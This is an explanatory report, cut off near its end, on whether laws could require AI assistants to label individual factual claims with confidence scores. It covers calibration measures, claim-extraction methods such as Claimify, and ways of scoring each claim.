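# Mandatory confidence labels on the factual claims in AI answers: can it be done, and would it help?

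## What a claim-level confidence label is

A claim-level confidence label is a mark inside an AI answer that shows how likely one particular statement is to be true. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it, and a wrong date in their answers reads as smoothly as a right one. Suppose a user asks about Marie Curie and the answer comes back with labels:

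> Marie Curie, born in Warsaw (98%) in 1867 (97%), won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 (99%) and was the first woman to teach at the Sorbonne (85%).

The percentages are made up, but the four statements are true. Each is a claim, meaning a statement that someone can check and find true or false, though the sentence could also be split into more or fewer claims. Each label is based on a confidence score between 0 and 1 (0.85 for the Sorbonne claim), which the provider, the company that offers the assistant to users, could instead show as a word or a colour. A reader who needs the Sorbonne fact for an essay can see from the label that it deserves a quick check. Whether a law could require providers to supply such labels, and whether they would help readers, depends on what happens between the model producing its text and the reader making a decision.

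Three more familiar notices differ from claim-level labels. The first is the general warning that most assistants carry. Gemini's, according to BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*, is a footnote reading "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." The same footnote appears under right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help a reader choose which sentence to check. The second is a mark that a text is AI-generated, which the EU's AI Act requires for some content. This mark concerns where the text came from, and the Curie sentence has the same origin whether or not its dates are right. The third, a confidence score for the whole answer, is much closer to a claim-level label and would be a good deal easier to produce than one.

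### Why one score for the whole answer fails

If the Curie sentence said 1911 instead of 1903, the answer would contain three true claims and one false one. The error would be plausible because Curie did win a Nobel Prize in 1911, for chemistry. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) use this mix of true and false claims to argue against whole-answer scores, because someone who knows only that a response has a confidence of 0.7 cannot tell which sentence to trust.

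The single number would also be ambiguous. Suppose the scoring works well, the false Nobel claim gets 0.40, and the other three keep their scores. The average of the four is 0.80 and the lowest is 0.40. If errors in the claims are independent, the chance that the whole sentence is right is the product of the four, about 0.32. A provider could defend printing any of these, but readers couldn't tell from any of them that the Nobel date is the doubtful claim. The ambiguity gets worse in longer answers. An answer with twenty claims, each scored 0.95, has an average of 0.95 but, if errors are again independent, only a 36% chance of being free of error.

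Readers disagree about what a single confidence mark on a whole response means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American users of AI chatbots and showed them mock-ups with one mark per response. Some took a percentage as the probability that the response was correct, others took it as the proportion of the response that was accurate, and several switched between interpretations during the interview. This ambiguity doesn't arise when a response contains only one factual claim, because the response and the claim are then the same thing.

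### Calibration and discrimination

The Sorbonne claim alone can't show whether 85% was too low. The claim is true, but a true claim is compatible with any score above zero. We can tell whether the scores are any good only by checking a large number of labels against the facts. Scores can be good in two separate ways.

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the claims are true, so about 80% of claims scored 0.8 are true. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, p(y = ŷ | p̂) = p̂, which means that among predictions ŷ with score p̂, the share that match the truth y equals p̂.

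Discrimination is how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the claims into groups with similar scores, take the gap in each group between the average score and the share of true claims, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

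ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − sₖ|

Here N is the number of claims, nₖ the number in group k, aₖ the share of that group that is true and sₖ its average score. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between each score pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For both measures lower is better. Take ten invented claims, seven of them true, to which a system has given only three different scores:

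| Score | Claims | True | Share true | Gap | Weighted gap | Squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 2 × 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.11. The squared differences add up to 2.11, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.211. (Ten claims are far too few for a real test. If the one true claim in the bottom row had been false, the gap there would have gone from 0.20 to 0.30.)

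Now score the same ten claims in two other ways:

| How the ten claims are scored | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, as above | 0.11 | 0.211 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 for every claim | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 for each true claim, 0.5 for each false one | 0.43 | 0.187 | 1 |

A provider that knew only its overall accuracy could print 70% beside every claim, and the labels would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A law that capped only ECE would encourage this. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the labels separate true claims from false ones. Here, though, it barely distinguishes the useless labels from the informative ones, because the informative labels' gain from separating true from false almost exactly cancels their penalty for poor calibration. The labels in the last row are poorly calibrated but useful. They badly understate how reliable the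 true claims are, yet a reader who checked only the claims marked 50% would catch every error.

In real systems, too, calibration can improve while ranking stays the same. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda applied Platt scaling, which refits raw scores to known outcomes without changing their order, to Llama-3.1, a small open model from 2024. On a set of trivia questions, the ECE fell from 0.046 to 0.013. A measure of how well the scores rank answers for acceptance or rejection stayed at 0.523 because it depends only on their order.

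### From the answer to the audit

A mandate depends on six steps, and a failure at any of them can defeat its purpose. Software extracts the claims from an answer and then gives each one a confidence score. The provider calibrates the scores, correcting them against claims already known to be true or false, and displays the result as a label. The reader acts on the label by checking the claim, dropping it or relying on it. Finally, someone audits the labels against the facts, because a provider could otherwise display any percentages it chose.

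An error in extracting claims can be invisible to the reader. In the system that Abbasli and colleagues built, a language model rewrites the answer as self-contained claims of at most 15 words, with names in place of pronouns. If such a program dropped the year from the faulty Curie sentence, the extracted claim would be "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics", which is true. The reader would then see a 99% label beside the original, false statement that she won it in 1911.

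Scoring can fail because the model often judges its own mistakes. With the researchers' claim-level method, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.006 on the trivia questions and 0.412 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that play on common misconceptions. The model stated the misconception and then expressed high confidence in it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so we can't infer much from its figures about the size of the problem in current models, but any system that checks claims only against its own beliefs can make this kind of error. Calibration can also fail when the subject changes. The researchers fitted their corrections on held-out questions from the same kind of material, and a correction that works for trivia may not work for drug doses.

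What a label displays is hard to separate from what readers do with it, because they act on what they take it to mean. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed would use the label to decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is roughly what advocates of labels hope for. Another took high confidence as a sign that the chatbot had already double-checked, so she didn't need to. In the same researchers' survey of 1,000 American AI users, people who verified answers mostly searched elsewhere or looked at the sources, and made little use of confidence information from the AI. This is weak evidence against labels, because assistants show users little confidence information.

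An audit needs people who can establish what is true, which is slow work. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the responses by hand, and the first report covers 22 questions. Full Fact was grading answers, whereas an auditor of labels would need enough claims at each confidence level to estimate what percentage are true, taken from the kinds of answers people actually request.

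### What assistants show users today

The help pages of the main assistants describe general warnings and links to sources, but no confidence labels on individual claims. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises users to check important information and cautions that "Confidence isn't reliability", meaning that ChatGPT may sound sure of an incorrect answer. ChatGPT can cite what it finds when it searches the web. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* advises users to scrutinize high-stakes answers and to open the sources that Claude cites after a search. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* acknowledges that Gemini can present inaccurate information as factual. Mistral AI's *Can I trust the models’ output?* recommends that users of the company's assistant, Le Chat, check whether its responses are accurate.

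Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* suggests that software developers have Claude cite quotes and sources for each claim it makes. Readers can check a claim against its citation, but the citation doesn't include an estimate of how likely the claim is to pass that check.

The best-known product that did mark individual statements was Google's Bard, now called Gemini. On 19 September 2023 Google added a button that compared a finished answer with what Google Search could find. Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* reported that at launch many of the sentences turned green or brown. Google later explained the colours, by then green and orange, on a help page. Green meant that Search had found content likely to be similar to the statement, while orange meant that it had found content likely to be different or had found nothing relevant. A statement was left uncoloured if there was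 too little information to evaluate it or if it was not meant as fact.

Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of design examples, classes the colours as a visual expression of uncertainty, but they fell short of being confidence labels. Green meant that a statement resembled something on the web, which may itself be wrong. Orange covered both contradicted and obscure statements, which a reader would want to treat very differently. No colour corresponded to a probability that could be tested for calibration. Users also had to request the check for each answer.

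Google appears to have dropped the feature. Its current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, covers source links but not double-checking or colours. A Google index of help pages still has the longer title, "View related sources and double-check responses from Gemini Apps". The change to the help page is probably recent, because that index also lists the Gemini app for Mac, which came out in April 2026 according to Google's *Release Notes* (2026). The notes from September 2025 to July 2026 record no removal, and if Google did withdraw the button, its reasons are unknown.

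### Where the proposal comes from

The idea that a language model should express its own confidence began as a research problem. Ulmer and colleagues found 53 relevant publications, the earliest from 2022. They credit two papers from that year with setting the direction. Lin and colleagues asked a model to state its confidence as a percentage, then trained it to make those percentages better calibrated. Mielke and colleagues had a separate program predict how confident the model should be and steered the wording of its answers to match.

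By 2025 some researchers were asking for models' confidence to be disclosed to users. In a study summarized by UC Irvine (2025), people trusted longer explanations from a language model more, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the university, concluded that answers should be worded to reflect the model's confidence, and called for language models to communicate transparently. His recommendation concerned how answers are designed and would let developers choose whether to follow it.

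People who work on regulation have been warier. In July 2023, New York University's Information Law Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, brought together 27 scholars and advocates to discuss rules for language models. According to *Regulating Large Language Models* (Friedl and Nicholas, 2024), participants saw that knowing a model's general limits does not tell a user where it will fail in a given context. A claim-level label is supposed to fill that gap, but they did not propose one. They preferred focusing on specific risks in specific sectors to imposing broad "truthfulness obligations", and expected rules that dictate how to identify misinformation to face serious free-speech objections in the United States. They agreed that any transparency duty would have to suit its purpose and audience, and some warned of "transparency washing".

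Full Fact now scores chatbots partly on how they communicate uncertainty, which puts some public pressure on providers but imposes no legal duty. A search for legislative proposals found no legislature that has considered requiring a confidence label on each claim.

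## Dividing an answer into claims

An assistant's answer is running text, with pronouns, bullet points and opinions mixed with the facts. Claim extraction has to turn it into a list of statements that each make sense alone.

The methods come from fact-checking and from research on how often language models get facts wrong. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) has a model break a biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) also rewrites each fact so that it can stand alone, then checks it with Google Search. VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024) extracts only verifiable statements and skips advice and opinion. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces a more elaborate method, Claimify.

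### Claimify step by step

Suppose this sentence follows the one about Marie Curie's birth, Nobel Prize and teaching: "She remains an inspiration, and her notebooks are still radioactive."

Claimify first uses ordinary software to split the answer into sentences. It then gives the language model each sentence separately, with some neighbouring sentences and the user's question as context.

In the second step, selection, the model drops sentences with nothing verifiable in them and trims the rest to what someone could verify. It should therefore cut "She remains an inspiration" and keep the part about the notebooks. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, it removed "mind blowing" from a sentence about spinning neutron stars and kept the figure of 600 rotations per second. Claimify runs this step three times and passes a sentence on if at least two runs find something verifiable.

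The third step is disambiguation. The model looks for words that could refer to several things and for grammar that allows several readings, then judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. Readers would agree that "her notebooks" means Curie's, but they might not agree on a sentence saying that AI has advanced "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture" at Company A and Company B, because each company might have worked on both or on only one. If the context shows that Company A builds solar panels and Company B cuts farms' water use, the model can rewrite the sentence to make clear which company worked on which.

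Finally, the model splits the clarified sentence into claims, such as "Marie Curie's notebooks are still radioactive". This step includes decontextualization, which means rewriting a claim so that it keeps its original meaning when read alone. If an answer about celebrities and the Middle East says only that John has called for peace, Claimify can add "a celebrity" and "in the Middle East" in square brackets to show that the model inferred those words.

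When context cannot settle an ambiguity, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. It discarded one item that credited Niels Bohr, Linus Pauling and others with quantum mechanics and electron shell theory without making clear who had worked on which. A fact-checker can reasonably skip such a sentence, but in a labelled answer it would appear with no label, and a reader couldn't tell it from an opinion. The loss is limited, since ambiguity removed at most 9% of sentences in Metropolitansky and Larson's test. Unlike an outside fact-checker, a provider can also have the assistant rewrite an ambiguous sentence before the user sees it.

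### Which sentences contain a claim

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 Microsoft Copilot answers containing 6,490 sentences. Three annotators who knew the field, one of them an author, marked which sentences contained at least one factual claim. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.44 in a first practice round. It rose to 0.54 after they discussed their disagreements and reached 0.72 in the final round.

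About 63% of the sentences in the main comparison contained a claim. At that rate, an alpha of 0.72 means that two annotators disagreed on roughly 13% of sentences, or about two in an average answer. In the first round, they would have disagreed on about a quarter. Alpha was higher, at 0.86, on the 82% of sentences where both annotators felt confident. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) reports a similar alpha of 0.80 on 60 sentences from scientific papers. Its annotators disagreed about the content of claims mainly when a complex sentence made several. A provider and a regulator would probably agree less often than colleagues do, because they have opposing interests and no practice rounds together.

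Selecting claims is still hard for newer models. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna, on finding the claims that annotators had marked in company filings. The best F1 score, which combines the share of marked text a model found with the share of its selections that were right, was 27.6 out of 100. The models did much better at sorting claims that the researchers had already picked out. Filings are long, and the annotators were looking for particular kinds of claim, such as those about a company's mission or culture, so finding them is harder than labelling a chatbot's answer.

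### One sentence, three divisions

Even people who agree that the Curie sentence contains claims can divide it differently:

| Number of claims | The claims |
|---|---|
| 3 | Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867; she won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903; she was the first woman to teach at the Sorbonne |
| 4 | She was born in Warsaw; she was born in 1867; she won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903; she was the first woman to teach at the Sorbonne |
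| 6 | She was born in Warsaw; she was born in 1867; she won a Nobel Prize in Physics; she won a Nobel Prize in 1903; she taught at the Sorbonne; no woman had taught there before her |

All three divisions are reasonable, and all the claims are true. With the wrong year, 1911, back in the sentence, two of the three claims in the first row are true, and three of the four in the second. In the third row all six are still true, because Curie did win a physics prize and did win a prize in 1911. The finest division removes the error from the claims, just as dropping the year would.

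Accuracy figures therefore depend on how the text is divided as well as on the text itself. In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) makes this point about factuality scores in general, and warns that an extractor can also turn a false claim into a true one. The extractor is a language model, and one that has learned about Curie might correct a wrong date to 1903.

Extraction can only produce claims that the sentence makes, so none of the divisions includes the fact that Curie shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. A 99% label on "won the Nobel Prize" would be right, since the claim is true of each of the three, but a reader could still conclude that she won alone.

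There is no natural point at which to stop dividing an answer into claims, as Metropolitansky and Larson show. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into a claim about each state, but it also yields "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". They left atomicity out of their quality measures for this reason. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) illustrate the problem in their poster by asking how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall". In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, they had people and language models list the facts in German administrative documents. Agreement stayed highly variable through several rounds of improving the guidelines, and annotators differed greatly in how finely they divided the text.

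If a law measured the average accuracy of labelled claims, a provider could exploit this freedom by adding certainties such as "Warsaw is a city", which would raise the average without telling readers anything. Trivial claims can also appear without any intent to cheat. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) reports that FActScore's method produced claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

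One way around the problem is to attach details to a claim as qualifiers instead of treating each one as a separate claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. Some methods split off the year and the exclusion as separate facts, while VeriScore keeps everything in one claim, so a single wrong detail makes the whole claim false. TriQua treats the population as the core claim and the year and the exclusion as its qualifiers. The software checks them together but can mark just one as wrong. In the faulty Curie sentence, it could mark "1911" without marking the physics prize. On biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's factuality scores were modestly closer to human ones than VeriScore's were, with an average gap about 4% to 10% smaller.

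### When a claim loses its context

A claim extracted from an answer can look complete but lack context needed to check it. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine an answer about a podcast episode on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. An extractor might produce "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker may then find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence, which concerned electric vehicles, was true.

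They tested this by having a language model write the fullest version of each extracted claim that the context allows. The system then searches for evidence on both the extracted claim and the fuller version, and compares the verdicts. For Claimify, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of claims with Google Search and 12.5% with Bing. The rates for the three other extraction methods were between 11.9% and 13.5%. Some of these differences probably come from the search engines returning different pages. Even so, at Claimify's rate, three or four claims in each answer could get a different verdict depending on how much context they included.

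The verdict can also be correct even when the evidence behind it does not support the original claim. If an answer calls Stephen Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies, and the extractor shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a search may confirm the short version with a page about another Miller who designs buildings. For about 7% to 8% of Claimify's claims, evidence supported both the short and full versions, but the evidence found for the short version did not support the full one. Readers could not detect this from a confidence label, because both versions would deserve a high score.

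### How many labels an answer would carry

The Copilot answers averaged about 16 sentences. If every extracted claim had its own label, the average number of labels per answer would be each method's total claims divided by 396, the number of answers. The table includes a fourth method, DnD, which splits sentences and restores their context in one step.

| Method | Claims extracted | Sentences with at least one claim | Labels per answer |
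|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 40% | 19 |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 58% | 32 |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 99% | 61 |
| DnD | 29,036 | 97% | 73 |

The same answer could thus carry 19 labels or 73, and the count also depends on the model. For the same collection of Copilot answers, Magomere and colleagues list 21 claims per answer with a small open model trained to perform VeriScore, and 28 with another that was given VeriScore's instructions. These answers are longer than those in comparable test sets. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, found about 25 claims per response in biographies and short factual write-ups, so it is fair to expect a few dozen labels on a detailed answer. A one-line reply might need only one or two.

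A low count can mean that facts are going unlabelled. To measure this, Metropolitansky and Larson broke sentences into small elements, some verifiable and some not, and checked which ones the claims covered. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good extractor should extract the stars and stripes but not "iconic". VeriScore missed 44% of the verifiable elements. Claimify missed 12%, though its true miss rate is somewhat higher because the comparison excluded sentences it had discarded as ambiguous. DnD missed only 8%, but it also turned about 80% of the unverifiable elements into claims, so a reader would see a percentage beside words like "iconic". Claimify correctly identified whether a sentence contained a claim 91.8% of the time, compared with 63.7% for DnD.

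The share of extracted claims that follow from the text was 99.0% for Claimify, 99.2% for VeriScore, 96.6% for SAFE and 89.1% for DnD. With 32 claims to an answer, a 1% error rate means that about a quarter of answers would contain at least one labelled claim that does not follow from the text, if errors are independent. With DnD, every answer would contain about eight.

Metropolitansky and Larson ran all the methods on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models may well do better. More recent evidence is limited but encouraging. *VetScore* (2026), on answers about animal health, reports a manual check of 120 passages that had been divided into claims. Eleven had problems, most of them minor, and correcting them barely changed the scores. The most common problem, found in five of the eleven, was a slight shift in meaning. The reviewers found no omissions or invented content.

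### Whether finer division improves verification

The evidence is mixed on whether dividing an answer into smaller claims improves checking, although a simple statement ought to be easier to check than a complicated one. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which finer division improved checking, and work from 2025 in which the best level of detail depended on the program doing the checking.

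Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation. They divided 399 complex rumours spread on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 smaller claims and had annotators mark the evidence for each. Dividing a rumour helped when every smaller claim came with its own evidence and a reliable verdict. When the researchers repeated the evidence for the whole rumour beside each claim, division did not improve the results and often made them worse. Wrong verdicts on the smaller claims also made the verdict on the whole rumour less accurate, more so than leaving a claim undecided. A provider that divides its answers finely would therefore need to look up evidence for each claim separately, which multiplies the cost.

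Dividing too much and dividing too little both hurt in the comparison by Magomere and colleagues, which covered six test settings:

| Method | Average number of claims | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Their own method | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9 |

Macro-F1 averages a checker's performance on supported and unsupported text. The methods differ in more than the number of claims, so the count can't explain the whole difference in scores. But the weakness of coarse division shows in the long Copilot answers, where DyDecomp caught only 8% of those containing unsupported material. Magomere and colleagues' own method caught half, which is still poor.

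The most direct test, *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), used 276 medical answers that earlier researchers had divided into 5,755 atomic claims. Annotators regrouped these into 2,524 "snippets", for example by keeping a lab value with its reference range or a diagnosis with the findings behind it. When GPT-5.4 judged the snippets instead of the atomic claims, its F1 score for spotting false ones rose from 0.32 to 0.43. All six models tested improved, four of them by a statistically significant amount. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because one false claim can make a whole snippet false. This can raise the share of false items, and F1 tends to rise with that share.

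The benefit also depended on who did the grouping. When software produced the snippets, GPT-5.4 kept its gain, but four of the other five models did worse than with atomic claims. On a set of health claims that were nearly all single sentences, one of the two automatic methods brought GPT-5.4 no gain.

Another remedy is to keep the claims small but give the checker the text they came from. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a version of this in which the model rechecks each atomic fact alongside the full original claim. Iqbal and colleagues found that when weaker models had the whole answer, atomic claims sometimes worked as well as or better than snippets.

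On this evidence, a law should not require answers to be split into the smallest possible claims on the ground that these are easier to verify. The better reason to split an answer is that a label should show where the error is. Iqbal and colleagues' own guidelines keep a false statement separate from the true ones around it, so that grouping doesn't hide it.

### Statements that resist division

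An extractor that splits a causal statement into separate claims can lose the causal link, which is the most important part. "Curie died of aplastic anaemia because of her exposure to radiation" contains two facts that are easy to confirm, her illness and her exposure. The link between them is a third claim and the hardest to establish. If the extractor lists only the first two, the reader sees two high percentages next to a causal statement that nobody has scored. Of the kinds of statement that annotators merged in Iqbal and colleagues' data, grouping helped most with chains of causes and conditions, where GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.30 to 0.39.

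Comparisons are also hard to divide. "Drug A is safer than drug B" cannot be split into one claim about each drug, because both could be safe or both dangerous. "Marie Curie was the first woman to teach at the Sorbonne" compares her with everyone who taught there earlier, so evidence that she taught there does little to support it.

Claim selection tends to leave out summaries. Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators that a sentence introducing or summing up others usually contains no claim. This avoids counting the same fact twice. But an answer can accurately describe three treatments that each have a small benefit, then conclude that treatment works well. The reader may remember mainly the conclusion, which would have no label.

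Predictions are usually left out too, because nobody can check them yet. Claimify discarded a sentence saying that a technology "could revolutionize transplantation". If an answer says that, according to CNN, solar power could dominate the US grid within ten years, the claim that CNN said so can still be checked. But readers could easily misread a 98% label on that claim as a 98% chance that solar power will dominate.

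Advice can be true in general but wrong for the person who asked. Iqbal and colleagues had annotators judge each snippet both as a general medical statement and as a statement about the particular patient or question. The two judgements differed for 4.9% of snippets. Designers of a labelling system would have to choose which judgement its percentage refers to.

Claims that are each true can also mislead together, as in the minor case of the shared Nobel Prize. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true. Omission is the most familiar cause. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between language models, notes that losing caveats, conditions or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading even when a fair amount of the content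 survives.

Changing the order of events can make an account false even when each fact in it is true. For *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a model retell the same events in a different order, and tested whether automatic checkers could tell the true summaries from the rearranged ones. In one true summary, a man is violent before a break-up. The rearranged version puts the violence after the woman starts seeing someone else, so she seems to have provoked it. FActScore, which checks one fact at a time, had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini from 2024, reached 0.64 when it judged the text as a whole. A stronger model would probably improve on 0.64, but it couldn't do much for a method that checks each fact separately.

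### From the claim back to the screen

An extracted claim is a rewritten sentence, but the reader sees the original, so software has to find the words each claim came from. *BALTO* (2026), which describes a way of training models to make fewer factual errors, does this by matching text. It looks for an exact copy first, then tries again ignoring formatting, then spacing, and then punctuation as well. If it can't isolate the faulty words, it marks the entire claim.

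The words that express a claim may not be next to each other in the answer. *LAQuer* (2025), which deals with tracing generated text back to its sources, gives the example of a claim about the time of some 911 calls that matches two separate stretches of the answer. Claims also overlap. "Marie Curie" belongs to every claim in her sentence, while "1903" belongs to just one, so a label is clearest directly after the words that only its own claim uses. This is easy to read with four claims, but with six, the labels for "won a Nobel Prize in Physics" and "won a Nobel Prize in 1903" would sit a few words apart and look like two opinions about the same thing. A label for anything the extractor inferred, such as Claimify's bracketed additions, has no words on the screen to attach to.

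Labelling whole sentences avoids most of this. It requires no extraction or matching, and if only sentences that contain a claim get a label, the number of labels per Copilot answer falls from 32 to about ten. Some systems already do this, including LoVeC, which has the model score each sentence as it writes.

The price is precision: as with a single score for the whole answer, the reader can't see which claim is doubtful. Sentence labels can also make an answer look worse than it is. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests with biographies by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, 73% of claims were correct but only 46% of sentences were correct throughout. The sentence scores were less informative as well. Across five models and two sets of questions, the best AUROC for claims ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, while no sentence-level method got above 0.72, and claims did better in every comparison. (The researchers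 left subjective claims out of the test but kept every sentence, which gave claims some advantage.)

Scoring claims did not always work better than scoring sentences. One method, which turns each statement into a question and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer, usually worked better with sentences. Bouchard and colleagues explain this with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". A question about her profession has several right answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a varying answer is weak evidence about whether the claim is true. The full sentence lists all five professions, so a question about it has one complete answer.

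A provider that labels whole sentences instead of single claims loses less precision if its model is more accurate. Claimify found an average of 3.3 claims in sentences that had any. If errors are independent, a model that gets 73% of claims right will get about 35% of such sentences completely right. That share rises to about 84% for a model that gets 95% of claims right, and 97% for one that gets 99% right.

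## Producing a confidence score for each claim

Once software has divided an answer into claims or sentences, it has to give each one a confidence score. It can base the score on the probabilities the model assigned to its words, agreement between repeated answers, the model's stated confidence, the model's internal activity, or outside evidence. Only outside evidence goes beyond what the model has learned.

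### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. A provider can save the probabilities of the tokens it picked and average them over the words that express a claim. Abbasli and colleagues use this average for open models, meaning those that anyone can download and run:

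average token probability = exp( (1/n) × Σₜ log pₜ )

Here n is the number of tokens in the claim and pₜ is the probability of token t. The score is a geometric mean, so one very improbable token pulls it down sharply. The raw product of the probabilities would penalize long claims, because each extra token lowers it.

Suppose an answer says that Curie "won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903", and the model gave the eight words these invented probabilities: won 0.60, the 0.95, Nobel 0.98, Prize 0.99, in 0.90, Physics 0.85, in 0.70, 1903 0.80. The product is 0.24 and the average is 0.84. Now change one word at a time, keeping the other probabilities the same:

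| Text | Probability of the new word | Average |
|---|---|---|
| won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | – | 0.84 |
| received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911 | 0.15 | 0.68 |

A token's probability reflects every way the sentence could have continued, so the score mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. "Received" lowers the score almost as much as a false date does, simply because "won" is the more usual word. *DECK* (2026), a classification of language-model errors, lists this as an open problem for long answers, since different stretches of text can express the same claim. Scoring only the date would separate 1903 from 1911 very well, but the software would have to identify which words state the fact, and in "the first woman to teach at the Sorbonne" several of them do.

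The method takes little extra computation because the model already calculates these probabilities. The remaining work is to extract the claims and match them to the original words. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial services don't give to outsiders.

The probabilities predict accuracy better for some models than for others. When Bouchard and colleagues averaged them over whole biographies, the average had a correlation with accuracy of 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for two Gemini 2.5 models.

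*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. It covered more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on long tasks with a single computable answer, such as multiplying matrices or predicting a program's output. Scores based on token probabilities beat stated confidence on both calibration and ranking. They were still weak on the smallest units, such as one entry in a matrix: within a single answer, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. Reasoning before answering made models more accurate but lowered AUROC by about 23%. These figures may not carry over to claims about the world, such as those about Marie Curie. But the effect of reasoning matters for labels, because current assistants reason before many of their answers.

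### Agreement across repeated answers

A model that knows a fact should repeat it, while a model that is guessing should guess differently each time. To use this, software asks the same question N more times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and counts how many of the new answers support the claim:

agreement(c) = (1/N) × Σⱼ [1 if answer j supports c, otherwise 0]

For the 1903 claim, if eight of ten new answers give 1903, one gives 1911 and one leaves out the date, the agreement is 0.8. Changing "won" to "received" doesn't affect the score, provided the software treats the two words as equivalent. A small program trained to detect whether one text implies another usually makes the comparison, and it can return a probability instead of a yes or no.

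The answer without a date could count differently. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) counts only contradictions, which would give the claim 0.9. Bouchard and colleagues tried both approaches on five models and two sets of questions, and counting support ranked claims better in all ten combinations. A detail seems less likely to be correct when the model leaves it out of its other answers.

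Semantic entropy measures how far the answers spread over different meanings. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, explain the idea: software groups answers that mean the same thing, then calculates how spread out the groups are:

H = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ

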